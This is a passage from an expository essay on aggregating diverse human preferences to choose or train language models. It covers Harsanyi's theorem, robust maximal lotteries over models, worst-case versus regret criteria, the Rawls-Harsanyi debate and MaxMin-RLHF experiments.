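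The hard panel ranked first, followed by the US sample, the soft panel, the full pool and the untrained model. The order was the same for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In direct comparisons at the largest size, the soft panel beat the full pool 52.0 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4), and the hard panel beat the full pool 61.8 percent of the time.

The soft panel's two points are the best indication of what reweighting achieved, but they reflect two changes. The soft panel removes the demographic imbalance, and it also removes the extra influence that the unweighted pool gives to people who made more comparisons.

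Better representation does not obviously explain the hard panel's larger lead, since both schemes have the same loss on average. Training repeatedly on a small dataset might have changed the model more, but when the researchers retrained with fewer steps to equalise the changes, the ranking stayed the same. However, they drew only one panel, and their confidence intervals do not account for how results might vary between panels. Although the panel matched US demographics, only 56 of its 145 members were in the US part of the PRISM study, so most were not American. The experiment shows that this kind of correction is practical and probably helps, but not how much it helps.

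### Harsanyi's theorem

All these methods add up people's preferences with fixed weights. The classical argument that a group judgement must take this form comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a fixed group of people and lotteries over outcomes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the conditions as follows:

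- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. That is, one can give each outcome a number so that a better lottery always has a higher average.
- So does the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that some set of positive weights a₁, …, aₙ makes the overall ranking agree with

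a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility.

By the third condition, two lotteries are equally good overall if each person has the same expected utility in both, so the overall value depends only on the list of individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each person's expected utility and, by the first condition, the overall value. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors supplied correct ones.

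The weights do not depend on which outcomes are under discussion, a consequence that *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) stresses. This rules out judging each option by its value to the subgroup it serves worst. Suppose the library is worth 1 to the first subgroup and 0 to the second, and the pool is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both options then score 0, but tossing a coin between them gives each subgroup an expected utility of one half and so scores one half. Under expected utility theory, a mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than either.

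Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and would rather give up the first condition. Greaves lists the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who have questioned whether an overall ranking has to satisfy it. The theorem also supports weighted sums more than maximal lotteries. Majority preferences can form a cycle, which violates the first condition, and the welfare that a maximal lottery maximises comes from a more general theory that scores pairs of outcomes instead of single ones.

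The theorem does not determine the weights. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for three outcomes describe exactly the same choices as 0, 10 and 30. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten changes nothing, so "equal weights" has no meaning until everyone's utility is in the same units. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) agrees that equal weights require the scale of each person's utility to be meaningful.

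One way to fix the units is to give everyone the same distance between their best and worst outcomes. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats this as one choice of common unit among many, each with its own weights. Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities directly, using what they know of each other's psychology. He later admitted in an encyclopedia entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), that such judgements often go wrong, especially across cultures, but denied that this makes them meaningless.

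A pairwise vote gives every preference the same weight by convention. This works even when nobody can compare people's utilities, but it treats a slight preference and a desperate need alike.

### Which population to count

Harsanyi's theorem takes the population as given. The law defines the population for an election, but nothing comparable exists for a chatbot, whose developer could count present users, future users or all citizens. Estimating the weights may seem pointless if nobody can say which population they describe.

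The purpose of the decision often settles which population to use, since the choice of target "determines the question answered" (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). Zou wanted to describe people who use AI assistants. Matching the sample to all US adults would have given too much weight to older and less educated people, who use assistants less, so Zou multiplied the number of adults in each combination of age and education by an estimated rate of AI use and weighted the sample to match the result. A government choosing an assistant for public services should count everyone entitled to those services, including people who have never used an assistant.

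Present users are a poor target when past decisions have affected who uses the product. A chatbot that handles Spanish badly will have few Spanish-speaking users, so weighting by current use gives the developer little reason to improve its Spanish. An advocate of fixed weights can reply that the developer should target the people who would use a better product, but that group is harder to measure.

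Future populations raise another difficulty, because their size may be uncertain as well as their make-up. Suppose the town is equally likely to stay at 10,000 people, with the first language group at 30 percent, or to grow to 20,000, with that group at 46 percent. The group's average share is 38 percent, which favours the pool. But its expected size is 6,100 out of an expected 15,000 people, or 40.7 percent, which favours the library. Harsanyi remarks that maximising total utility is equivalent to maximising average utility when the number of people is fixed. The number is not fixed here, so anyone who wants each possible resident to count equally should use 40.7 percent.

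Sometimes several target populations remain defensible. The chooser can then calculate the result for each, and if the results are the same, the choice of target does not matter. If they differ, someone has to decide whose preferences should count. Hedging over a range of populations still requires that decision, because someone has to choose which populations to include.

### When the average hides a badly served subgroup

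A model can do well on average but badly for some people. Petrova and colleagues found that Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among 18- to 34-year-olds in the US and second among those in the UK. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. Khalaf and colleagues report that the model that does best in the pooled data from one large leaderboard does much worse in some languages.

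Supporters of equal counting can reply that a subgroup's win rate does not show how many people are dissatisfied. In the population of 800 EN and 200 ES members, 80 percent of EN members prefer model 1 to model 3, and 80 percent of ES members prefer model 3. Choosing model 1 therefore disappoints 160 people in each subgroup. Switching to model 3 would satisfy these 320 people and disappoint the other 680. The ES members look badly served because most of them are on the losing side, but the 160 EN members who wanted model 3 have lost just as much, and no subgroup statistic draws attention to them.

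That reply works if each disappointment matters equally. If model 3 is just convenient for English speakers but is the only model Spanish speakers can use, counting preferences understates what the Spanish speakers lose without it. Harsanyi's framework can account for this by assigning the Spanish speakers larger utilities while still counting every person once, provided someone can measure the difference.

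Repeated decisions raise an objection that is harder to answer. A subgroup with a fifth of the population and settled preferences may lose every vote for years, even if each vote counts everyone equally, and fixed weights do not compensate it for earlier losses. A defender of the average can reply that a series of decisions should be judged as a whole, with utilities that reflect how much worse a tenth defeat is than a first. But pairwise comparisons do not record that difference, so in practice the pooled margin will still not reflect it.

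## The case for withstanding every plausible population

Deciding for one estimated population works when somebody can defend the estimate, but often the chooser can give only a range. A town about to merge with its neighbour may know that one language group will make up between 40 and 80 percent of the residents, but have no good reason to think any share in that range more likely than another. It can then look for a lottery that does tolerably well across the whole range.

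### The robust lottery

The chooser starts with a plausible set, which contains a margin matrix M for every population she wants to be safe against. She scores each lottery p by its lowest average margin over every opponent q and every matrix in the set:

V(p) = minimum over M and q of pᵀMq

Here pᵀMq is the average margin of p over q in population M. A robust lottery is one with the highest score, and at least one always exists. Adding populations to the set can lower the highest score but never raise it. As with a single population, no score is above zero, so the guaranteed win rate is never above 50 percent.

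In the EN/ES example, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3 by 0.6 in both subgroups, while EN prefers model 1 to model 3 by 0.6 and ES prefers model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. Suppose that EN could have any weight from 0 to 1. Again, only the two extremes need checking. With A, B and C as the probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3, the lowest margins are:

- Against model 1: -0.6B - 0.6C, when everyone belongs to EN.
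- Against model 2: 0.6A - 0.6C, whatever the weights.
- Against model 3: 0.6B - 0.6A, when everyone belongs to ES.

Choosing any single model with certainty gives a lowest margin of -0.6, which is a win rate of 20 percent. A lottery over the models can guarantee a win rate of 40 percent. If C is zero, the first and third margins are equal when A = 2B, so the lottery is (2/3, 1/3, 0) and both margins are -0.2.

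No lottery can do better, because an opponent can hold every lottery to an average of -0.2 or less. He does this by fielding model 1 in an all-EN population two thirds of the time and model 3 in an all-ES population one third of the time. Against him, models 1 and 2 each average -0.2, and model 3 averages -0.4. The chooser could have secured 50 percent in any single population, but she falls ten points short because she must choose before learning which population she faces, while the opponent already knows.

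The lottery includes model 2, which loses to model 1 in both subgroups, and leaves out model 3, which ES prefers to model 1, because adding model 2 improves the lottery's margin against model 3 in ES by more. Moving one percentage point of probability from model 1 to either model lowers the lottery's margin against model 1 in EN by 0.006. In ES, the same move raises the margin against model 3 by 0.012 if the point goes to model 2, which beats model 3, but by only 0.006 if it goes to model 3, which ties with itself.

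The 40 percent is an average over draws. If the draw picks model 2, the group has a model that 80 percent of people would swap for model 1. If the group must choose one model without a draw, all three guarantee the same 20 percent, so comparing their worst cases gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Game theorists had already studied players who are unsure of the payoffs. In Aghassi and Bertsimas's *Robust game theory* (2006), every player guards against the worst payoff matrix in a set. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016) extends the idea to players who are unsure of the probabilities of different payoffs, and includes ordinary, Bayesian and robust games as special cases. In the game behind the robust lottery, only the chooser is uncertain. Khalaf and colleagues therefore consider it closer to a robust Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy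 and a follower responds. That suits collective choice, where the opponent is a standard of comparison and faces no uncertainty.

### Three requirements that determine the score

A chooser could score lotteries in other ways, for example by averaging the guarantees in the best and worst populations. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the worst-case score is the only one that meets three requirements:

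1. When the plausible set contains a single matrix, the score of p is its ordinary guarantee in that population, so the rule selects a maximal lottery.
2. When the chooser is unsure which of two plausible sets is right, the score of p is the lower of its scores on the two. Formally, this is its score on the smallest convex set that contains both. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.
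3. A small change in the plausible set changes the score only slightly.

The proof begins with a set made up of finitely many matrices and all their mixtures, which can be built by starting from one matrix and merging in the others one at a time. By the second requirement, the score of p on this set is its lowest score on any of the original matrices. By the first, each of those scores is an ordinary guarantee, so the score of p on the set is the lowest of these guarantees. Including the mixtures does not lower it, because a lottery that has an average margin of at least G over every opponent in two populations also has at least G in any blend of them.

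Some convex sets have curved boundaries and cannot be formed by mixing the members of a finite list. For such a set, we can choose finitely many members so that every other member is within a small distance ε of one of them. The lowest guarantee among the chosen members differs from the lowest in the whole set by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the third requirement extends the result to the whole set. If linear inequalities bound the range of subgroup weights, the range has finitely many corners, so the first two requirements are enough.

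The theorem depends mostly on the second requirement, which already assumes caution. Someone who averages the best and worst guarantees satisfies the first and third requirements but rejects the second, and the theorem gives her no reason to accept it. It shows that anyone already willing to act on the worse of two hypotheses has only one way to score a lottery.

### Why the worst case is also the largest regret

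Worst-case choice has a bad reputation among decision theorists. Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and objected that it can ignore evidence. Suppose a clinic has an old treatment that cures 50 percent of patients and a new one that cures either 45 or 90 percent. A worst-case chooser keeps the old treatment, giving up a possible gain of 40 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of five.

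A trial would not change her decision. If she adopts the new treatment whenever the trial goes well, she could adopt a worse treatment because of a lucky result. This makes her expected cure rate slightly below 50 percent if the new treatment's true rate is 45 percent, so her worst case is better if she ignores the trial.

Savage proposed minimising the largest regret instead. The regret of a choice is how far it falls short of the best choice available in the same circumstances. Keeping the old treatment has a regret of 40 points if the new one cures 90 percent, and adopting the new one has a regret of at most five, so minimising the largest regret means adopting it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

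The robust lottery is one of those special cases. The best attainable guarantee is zero in every population, because every population has a maximal lottery. Hence:

regret of p in population M = 0 - guarantee of p in population M

The largest regret over the plausible set is -V(p), so the lottery with the highest worst-case guarantee also minimizes the largest regret. In the clinic example, the best achievable cure rate depends on the facts, and the worst-case chooser focuses on the case where little is achievable. Here, however, a win rate of 50 percent is achievable in every population, so a low score always means that a different lottery would have done better. In the EN/ES example, the lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0) never falls more than ten points short of what is achievable, while model 1 alone falls 30 points short if everyone belongs to ES.

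The equivalence holds because lotteries are judged by what they guarantee against every opponent. It fails when the chooser only wants to do well against one fixed incumbent. Suppose model 1 is already in service and the organiser judges a lottery only by its margin over model 1. The worst-case rule keeps model 1, because any replacement would lose in EN, while model 1 ties with itself in every population. The regret rule splits the probability equally between models 1 and 3. Keeping model 1 would forgo a margin of 0.6 if everyone belongs to ES, and switching to model 3 would lose by 0.6 if everyone belongs to EN, but the equal split has a regret of 0.3 in either case. Savage's objection therefore still applies to worst-case decisions about whether to replace an incumbent.

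Minimising regret has its own known weakness, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a third option can change the choice between the first two. Robust lotteries have the same weakness. If only models 1 and 3 are available and EN can have any weight, the robust lottery gives each model a probability of one half and guarantees a win rate of 35 percent. Adding model 2 reduces the probability of model 3 to zero.

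Manski argues that such a violation is not a sound reason to reject minimax regret. The violation is hard to object to in this example, because model 2 protects against model 3 better than model 3 does, and the guarantee rises from 35 to 40 percent. But a robust lottery does depend on the full list of alternatives, so an organiser should decide which alternatives to allow before computing the lottery.

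### Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule

The best-known defence of worst-case choice under unknown probabilities is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989). It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single estimate of urn B explains this, because black and red would both need a probability below one half.

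Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person considers a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If she thinks between 40 and 60 of the balls in urn B are black, she values a bet on either colour from that urn at $40 and a bet on urn A at $50.

They then ask which preferences fit this rule. Most of their conditions are standard, such as transitivity. Two are specific to it:

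- *Certainty independence.* If a person prefers one option to another, she still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure thing.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person satisfies all the conditions exactly when she acts as if she had a set of probability distributions and chose the option whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that her preferences determine the set uniquely, unless she is indifferent between all options.

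The robust lottery fits this framework. The chooser does not know which subgroup the judge will come from or which opponent the lottery will meet. Her payoff is the lottery's margin over that opponent in that subgroup. She maximises her lowest expected payoff across every plausible set of weights and every possible opponent. But Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set of probabilities from a person's choices, while a committee using robust lotteries has to write its set down and defend it, and their theorem does not help the committee decide which populations are plausible.

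Uncertainty aversion also distinguishes this approach from Harsanyi's, whose first condition implies that a mixture of two equally good options is never better than either one. If only models 1 and 3 are available, each guarantees 20 percent, while a coin toss between them guarantees 35 percent. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's condition for group choices would say that the chooser should assign probabilities, however rough, to the possible weights and maximise the expected result.

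Someone who wants a choice to withstand every plausible population can argue that rough probabilities would make the decision look better founded than it is. This argument is strongest for a population that does not exist yet, such as the future users of a product. It is weak when past censuses show how fast subgroup sizes usually change, because those censuses provide a basis for probabilities.

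### Weights within a fixed distance of the reference

Khalaf and colleagues define the plausible set by reference weights and a radius rho. It contains all weights w whose total variation distance from the reference weights r is at most rho:

½(|w₁ - r₁| + … + |wₖ - rₖ|) ≤ rho

The factor of one half appears because moving a share of the population from one subgroup to another changes both subgroups' weights. With a radius of zero, the robust lottery is the maximal lottery for the reference weights. With a radius of one, every possible mix is plausible.

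The formula for the lowest margin in a single pairwise contest carries over to lotteries. If g₁, …, gₖ are a lottery's margins over an opponent in the subgroups, the most damaging move again takes a share rho from the subgroup with the highest margin to the one with the lowest:

lowest average margin = reference average - rho × (highest g - lowest g)

The lottery's score is the smallest of these values across opponents. The radius thus determines how much higher the average margin must be to offset disagreement among the subgroups. At a radius of 0.2, a lottery whose margins vary by 0.5 across subgroups needs an average 0.1 higher to match one whose margins are the same in every subgroup.

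As before, the formula requires every subgroup's reference weight to be at least rho. Khalaf and colleagues also require that no reference weight exceed 1 - rho, but with two or more subgroups this follows from the first condition. The first condition is restrictive when a subgroup is small. In the data they took from LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, only 2,565 of 37,109 votes came from people writing in Chinese. If the reference weights equal the subgroups' vote shares, the formula is guaranteed to be exact only up to a radius of 0.069.

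### The EN/ES example with a limited range

Suppose the reference weight of EN is 0.6 and the radius is 0.2, so EN has between 40 and 80 percent of the population. At the reference weights, model 1 beats model 3 by 0.12 and is the Condorcet winner. If EN has only 40 percent, model 1 loses to model 3 by 0.12, so its guaranteed win rate is 44 percent.

As before, the best hedge uses model 2. If its probability is B, the lowest margin against model 1 is -0.6B, and against model 3 it is -0.12(1 - B) + 0.6B. They are equal when B is 1/11, which gives the lottery (10/11, 1/11, 0). The formula confirms its score:

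| Opponent | Margin in EN | Margin in ES | Reference average | Range | Average minus 0.2 × range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | -0.055 | -0.055 | -0.055 | 0 | -0.055 |
| Model 2 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Model 3 | 0.600 | -0.491 | 0.164 | 1.091 | -0.055 |

The guaranteed win rate is 47.3 percent, or 3.3 points more than model 1 alone. Whether that is worth having depends on what the weight of EN turns out to be:

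| Actual weight of EN | Model 1 alone | (10/11, 1/11, 0) | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25.5% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 36.4% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 47.3% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 47.3% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 47.3% | 40% |

Hedging protects against a wrong reference weight but gives up a lot if the weight is right. In that case, the small hedge lowers the guaranteed win rate from 50 to 47.3 percent, and the full hedge lowers it to 40 percent. The small hedge does better than model 1 only if the weight of EN is below about 45 percent, and the full hedge does better only if that weight is below one third.

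A chooser who could assign probabilities would often decline to hedge. Suppose she thinks that the weight of EN is either 0.4 or somewhere above one half. The small hedge gains 3.3 points in the first case and loses 2.7 in the second, so it raises her expected guarantee only if the first case has a probability above 5/11. The full hedge, compared with model 1 in the same way, does so only if the probability that everyone belongs to ES is above one third. The robust rule ignores these probabilities. It gives a population at the edge of the range as much influence as the reference population, and none to a population just outside the range.

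Hedging can raise the guaranteed win rate by at most rho, or two percentage points at a radius of 0.02. The maximal lottery for the reference weights guarantees a margin of zero at those weights. Changing the weights lowers a lottery's guaranteed margin by at most the sum of the absolute changes, which is at most 2 × rho within the plausible set. This lottery therefore guarantees a margin of at least -2 × rho throughout the set, which is a win rate of at least 50 percent minus rho, and no lottery can guarantee more than 50 percent. In this example, hedging gains nothing up to a radius of 0.1, because model 1 does not lose to any alternative within that range.

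### Turning the problem into one linear program

With many alternatives and subgroups, finding a robust lottery by hand is impractical. The direct approach is to find the lottery that maximises t, where its average margin over each opponent must be at least t at every plausible set of weights. There are infinitely many such sets, and even listing the corners can be laborious. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this with linear programming duality, which replaces the search for the worst weights with a search for the best lower bound.

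One can picture the lower bound as a ceiling on the margins. For a given opponent, let L be the lottery's lowest subgroup margin, choose a ceiling H that is at least L, and count every margin above H as H. Reducing margins cannot raise an average, and the reduced margins all lie between L and H, so moving a share rho lowers their average by at most rho × (H - L). Therefore:

lowest average margin ≥ reference average of the reduced margins - rho × (H - L)

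This inequality holds for every ceiling, and the best ceiling makes the two sides equal. If H is the highest margin, the right-hand side is the average-minus-range formula. If H equals L, the right-hand side is the lowest subgroup margin, which is correct when the radius is large enough to include a population in which everyone belongs to that subgroup.

Suppose that three subgroups have reference weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the lottery's margins in them are -0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the radius is 0.15. The reference average is 0.02, and the simple formula gives 0.02 - 0.15 × 0.6 = -0.07. But the third subgroup has a weight of only 0.1, so the other 0.05 must come from the second, and the true minimum is -0.055. A ceiling of 0.2 on the margins lowers their average to -0.01 and their range to 0.3, which gives the true minimum, -0.01 - 0.15 × 0.3 = -0.055. The simple formula's value is too low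 here, but the formula never overstates the guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the worst case over a total variation ball for general probability distributions, at any radius from zero to one.

Since every ceiling gives a valid lower bound, a single linear program can maximise t over the ceilings and the lottery together. Its size grows in proportion to the number of alternatives m times the number of subgroups K. For the LMArena data, with 23 models and four languages, Khalaf and colleagues' version has 162 variables and 300 constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints on some variables. Standard software solves a program of that size almost instantly.

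### Adding a budget

The program can also include any condition that is linear in the probabilities. If alternative i costs cᵢ, the condition c₁p₁ + … + cₘpₘ ≤ b keeps the expected cost within a budget b. Khalaf and colleagues mention limits on response time and minimum scores on a separate benchmark as other possibilities. A committee dividing a grant could cap each applicant's share.

With no budget limit and every mix of the four languages allowed, Khalaf and colleagues obtained a lottery that gives a probability of 36.3 percent to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7 percent to DeepSeek R1, 27.4 percent to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7 percent to Opus 4. At the prices they list, this costs about $1.61 per million input tokens on average, compared with $1.25 for Gemini alone. Opus 4 costs $15, so its 6.7 percent share accounts for about a dollar of the $1.61. A budget below $1.61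 would probably reduce that share first. The budget limits only the average cost, so an organiser who can never pay $15 has to remove Opus 4 from the list.

A budget limits the chosen lottery but not its opponents. The guarantee may therefore fall below 50 percent even when the weights are known, because an opponent that exceeds the budget cannot itself be chosen. The best affordable guarantee may also vary from one population to another, in which case maximising the worst case no longer minimises the largest regret.

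### How many alternatives a lottery needs

A lottery over hundreds of alternatives would be hard to explain and expensive to run. Khalaf and colleagues prove that a lottery over relatively few can come close to the best score. If the radius meets the condition for the average-minus-range formula, some lottery has a score within ε of the best and uses no more alternatives than the larger of these two numbers:

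(8/ε²) × ln(4m) and (32 × rho²/ε²) × ln(8mK)

The proof constructs a new lottery by drawing repeatedly from a robust lottery and giving each alternative a probability equal to its share of the draws. After enough draws, the new lottery probably has nearly the same margin as the original over every opponent in every subgroup. Since this has a positive probability, at least one such lottery exists.

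Khalaf and colleagues suggest that this result supports their finding that robust lotteries tend to use few models. But it does not restrict the number of models at the scale of their data. With 23 models and an ε of 0.1, which is five points of win rate, the first expression is about 3,600. At that ε, it is smaller than the number of alternatives only when there are more than about 8,300 alternatives. The result matters for very large problems because the bound grows slowly. Going from ten thousand to a million alternatives raises the first expression only from about 8,500 to 12,200.

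### A stable guarantee does not mean a stable lottery

Robust lotteries, like maximal lotteries, can change sharply when the weights shift slightly. In the EN/ES example with a radius of 0.1, a one-point change in the reference weight of EN has this effect:

| Reference weight of EN | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.485 | 0.448 | 0.005 | 0.546 | 47.1% |
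| 0.495 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0 | 47.1% |

The sudden change comes at a reference weight of about 0.49, where two ways of hedging are equally good. Below that weight, mixing in model 3 is the better way to protect model 1, and above it, mixing in model 2 is better. The maximal lottery's jump was at one half. The third requirement above only requires the score to change gradually, and a tiny difference in score can decide between two very different lotteries.

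An organiser who also wants a steady lottery can usually have one with little loss in its guaranteed win rate. If the reference weight moves from 0.485 to 0.495 and she keeps the old lottery, its guaranteed win rate is 46.7 percent, about 0.4 points below the best available. She can also limit how far each probability may move from its previous value, which adds only linear conditions to the program.

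## The case for protecting every subgroup equally, whatever its size

A robust lottery protects small subgroups because the chooser does not know how small they are. She also has a reason to protect them even when she knows their sizes. Suppose a town has 800 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers, and the council is choosing a language model to answer questions about public services. The Spanish speakers arguably have as strong a claim to good answers as the English speakers, even though there are fewer of them. On this view, the council should judge each lottery by its guaranteed win rate in the subgroup it serves worst, whatever that subgroup's size.

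### One formula with two justifications

Let g₁, …, gₖ be a lottery's margins over some opponent in the subgroups. A weighted average of these numbers cannot be lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when that subgroup has all the weight. Therefore:

minimum of w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ over all possible weights = smallest of g₁, …, gₖ

This holds for every opponent, so the lottery that is best for its worst-served subgroup is also the robust lottery with a radius of one. In the three-model example, this lottery picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third, and guarantees a win rate of 40 percent in both EN and ES.

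The two justifications lead to different advice once the council has a reliable census. If it hedged only because it was unsure of the weights, it should now choose model 1, which guarantees 50 percent in the town as a whole but only 20 percent among Spanish speakers. If it hedged because both subgroups have equal claims, it should keep the lottery, which guarantees 40 percent both in the town as a whole and among Spanish speakers. The advice differs even when the council has only a rough estimate. If it knows only that EN forms between 40 and 80 percent of the town, and uncertainty is its sole concern, it should choose the small hedge (10/11, 1/11, 0), which guarantees Spanish speakers just 25.5 percent.

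The two views also differ on which information is useful. If all subgroups have equal claims whatever their size, a census is useful only for checking that a subgroup has any members. A better survey of Spanish speakers' preferences, however, could change the decision even if they were one percent of the town.

The smaller a subgroup is, the more wins the council gives up overall by ignoring size. Suppose the town has 990 English speakers and 10 Spanish speakers, and each resident compares the council's draw with the strongest opponent in her own subgroup. On average, model 1 wins 495 comparisons among English speakers and 2 among Spanish speakers, while the lottery wins 396 and 4. Choosing the lottery over model 1 would therefore give up 99 wins among English speakers to gain 2 among Spanish speakers.

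### Rawls and Harsanyi on the worst-off

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people agreeing on the basic institutions of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, talents or interests. He argued that they would judge each arrangement by how well its least advantaged members fare, a standard he called the difference principle.

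Harsanyi (1975) set out Rawls's reasons and rejected them in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a long review of Rawls's book. Rawls thought that people behind the veil should not use probabilities for which they have no evidence, and that they could more easily justify a cautious choice to their descendants. He also thought that sacrificing a worse-off person's interests for others' larger gains treats her merely as a means.

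Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment since the 1950s, but he gave each person an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the society. A rational person would then choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. In the town, she would have an 80 percent chance of being an English speaker and a 20 percent chance of being a Spanish speaker, so she would weight the subgroups by their population shares.

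In his review of Rawls, Harsanyi objects that someone who looks only at the worst case acts as if it were certain or nearly certain. His point is about probability, though people often summarise it as a charge of extreme risk aversion. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which you can reach in time only by plane. The plane might crash, so under the worst-case rule you should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the Chicago job.

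He adds that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you choose to bet $100 on a candidate winning an election rather than losing it, you act as if her chance of winning is at least one half. But this example shows only that each choice, taken alone, fits some probability, and no single probability fits the bets people usually make on Ellsberg's urns. Rejecting probabilities does not by itself lead to Rawls's rule. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without known probabilities, including minimising the largest regret.

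Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that critics had confused the worst-off criterion for fairness with the worst-case rule for uncertainty. He called them "two very different things" and said he would defend the first without relying on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a technical dispute about decision theory. Once the town's census is complete, the council can protect Spanish speakers without overestimating the chance of anything, so the example of the plane does not count against doing so.

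Other examples of Harsanyi's involve no uncertainty. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the second patient because he is worse off. Rawls replied that he meant his principle for the basic institutions of society, not for how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi objected that a country also has to decide whether scarce medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most ill, and he asked how many people a decision must affect before the moral principles change.

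Harsanyi's examples show why absolute priority for the worst-off is hard to accept. Rawls also restricted his argument to the basic structure of society, and choosing a chatbot is hardly part of that. The worst-served subgroup may not be badly off either, since its members could be rich people who dislike the winning model's prose style. The claim to equal protection is more convincing when everyone is entitled to a service and some people could not otherwise use it, as with Spanish speakers who need to understand the town's rules on housing.

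One can also give the worst-off extra weight without giving them absolute priority. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin uncompelling, but notes that the sum of utilities is only one of many things morality might tell us to maximise. Suppose the council scores each lottery by a weighted average of its guaranteed win rate in the whole town and its guaranteed win rate in the worst-served subgroup. With 800 English and 200 Spanish speakers, moving one percentage point of probability from model 1 to model 2 lowers the town's rate by 0.3 points and raises the Spanish speakers' rate by 0.6, until both rates reach 40 percent. The council should therefore adopt the full hedge if it gives the worst-served subgroup more than a third of the weight, and choose model 1 if it gives less.

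### Training a language model for its worst-served subgroup

Machine-learning researchers brought the worst-off criterion into the training of language models in 2024. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began with the usual practice of fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons. With enough data, this model learns the average preference, weighted by each subgroup's share of the data. They proved that the resulting language model falls short of one tailored to a subgroup by at least

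C × ε × (1 - η)

where η is the subgroup's share, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other subgroups, and C depends on the reward model and the training settings. The bound rises as the subgroup becomes smaller or more unusual.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare a common model with a separate model for each subgroup in what they call an impossibility result. If two subgroups have different ideal models, no single model can be ideal for both, including one trained to protect the worst-off. The theorem shows that averaging harms small subgroups, but not that another way of training a common model would do less harm overall.

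Their alternative has two stages. The first learns several reward models without data on who belongs to which subgroup. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. The second stage trains the language model. At each step, it finds the subgroup with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

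In the larger experiment, GPT-4 played the part of human judges with different preferences. When the two subgroups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of choices in one and 70 percent in the other. At a ratio of ten to one, it predicted 72 percent in the larger subgroup and only 42 percent in the smaller, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, for three pairs of subgroups and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original model:

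| Training method | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest subgroup reward | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| One reward, equal data | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

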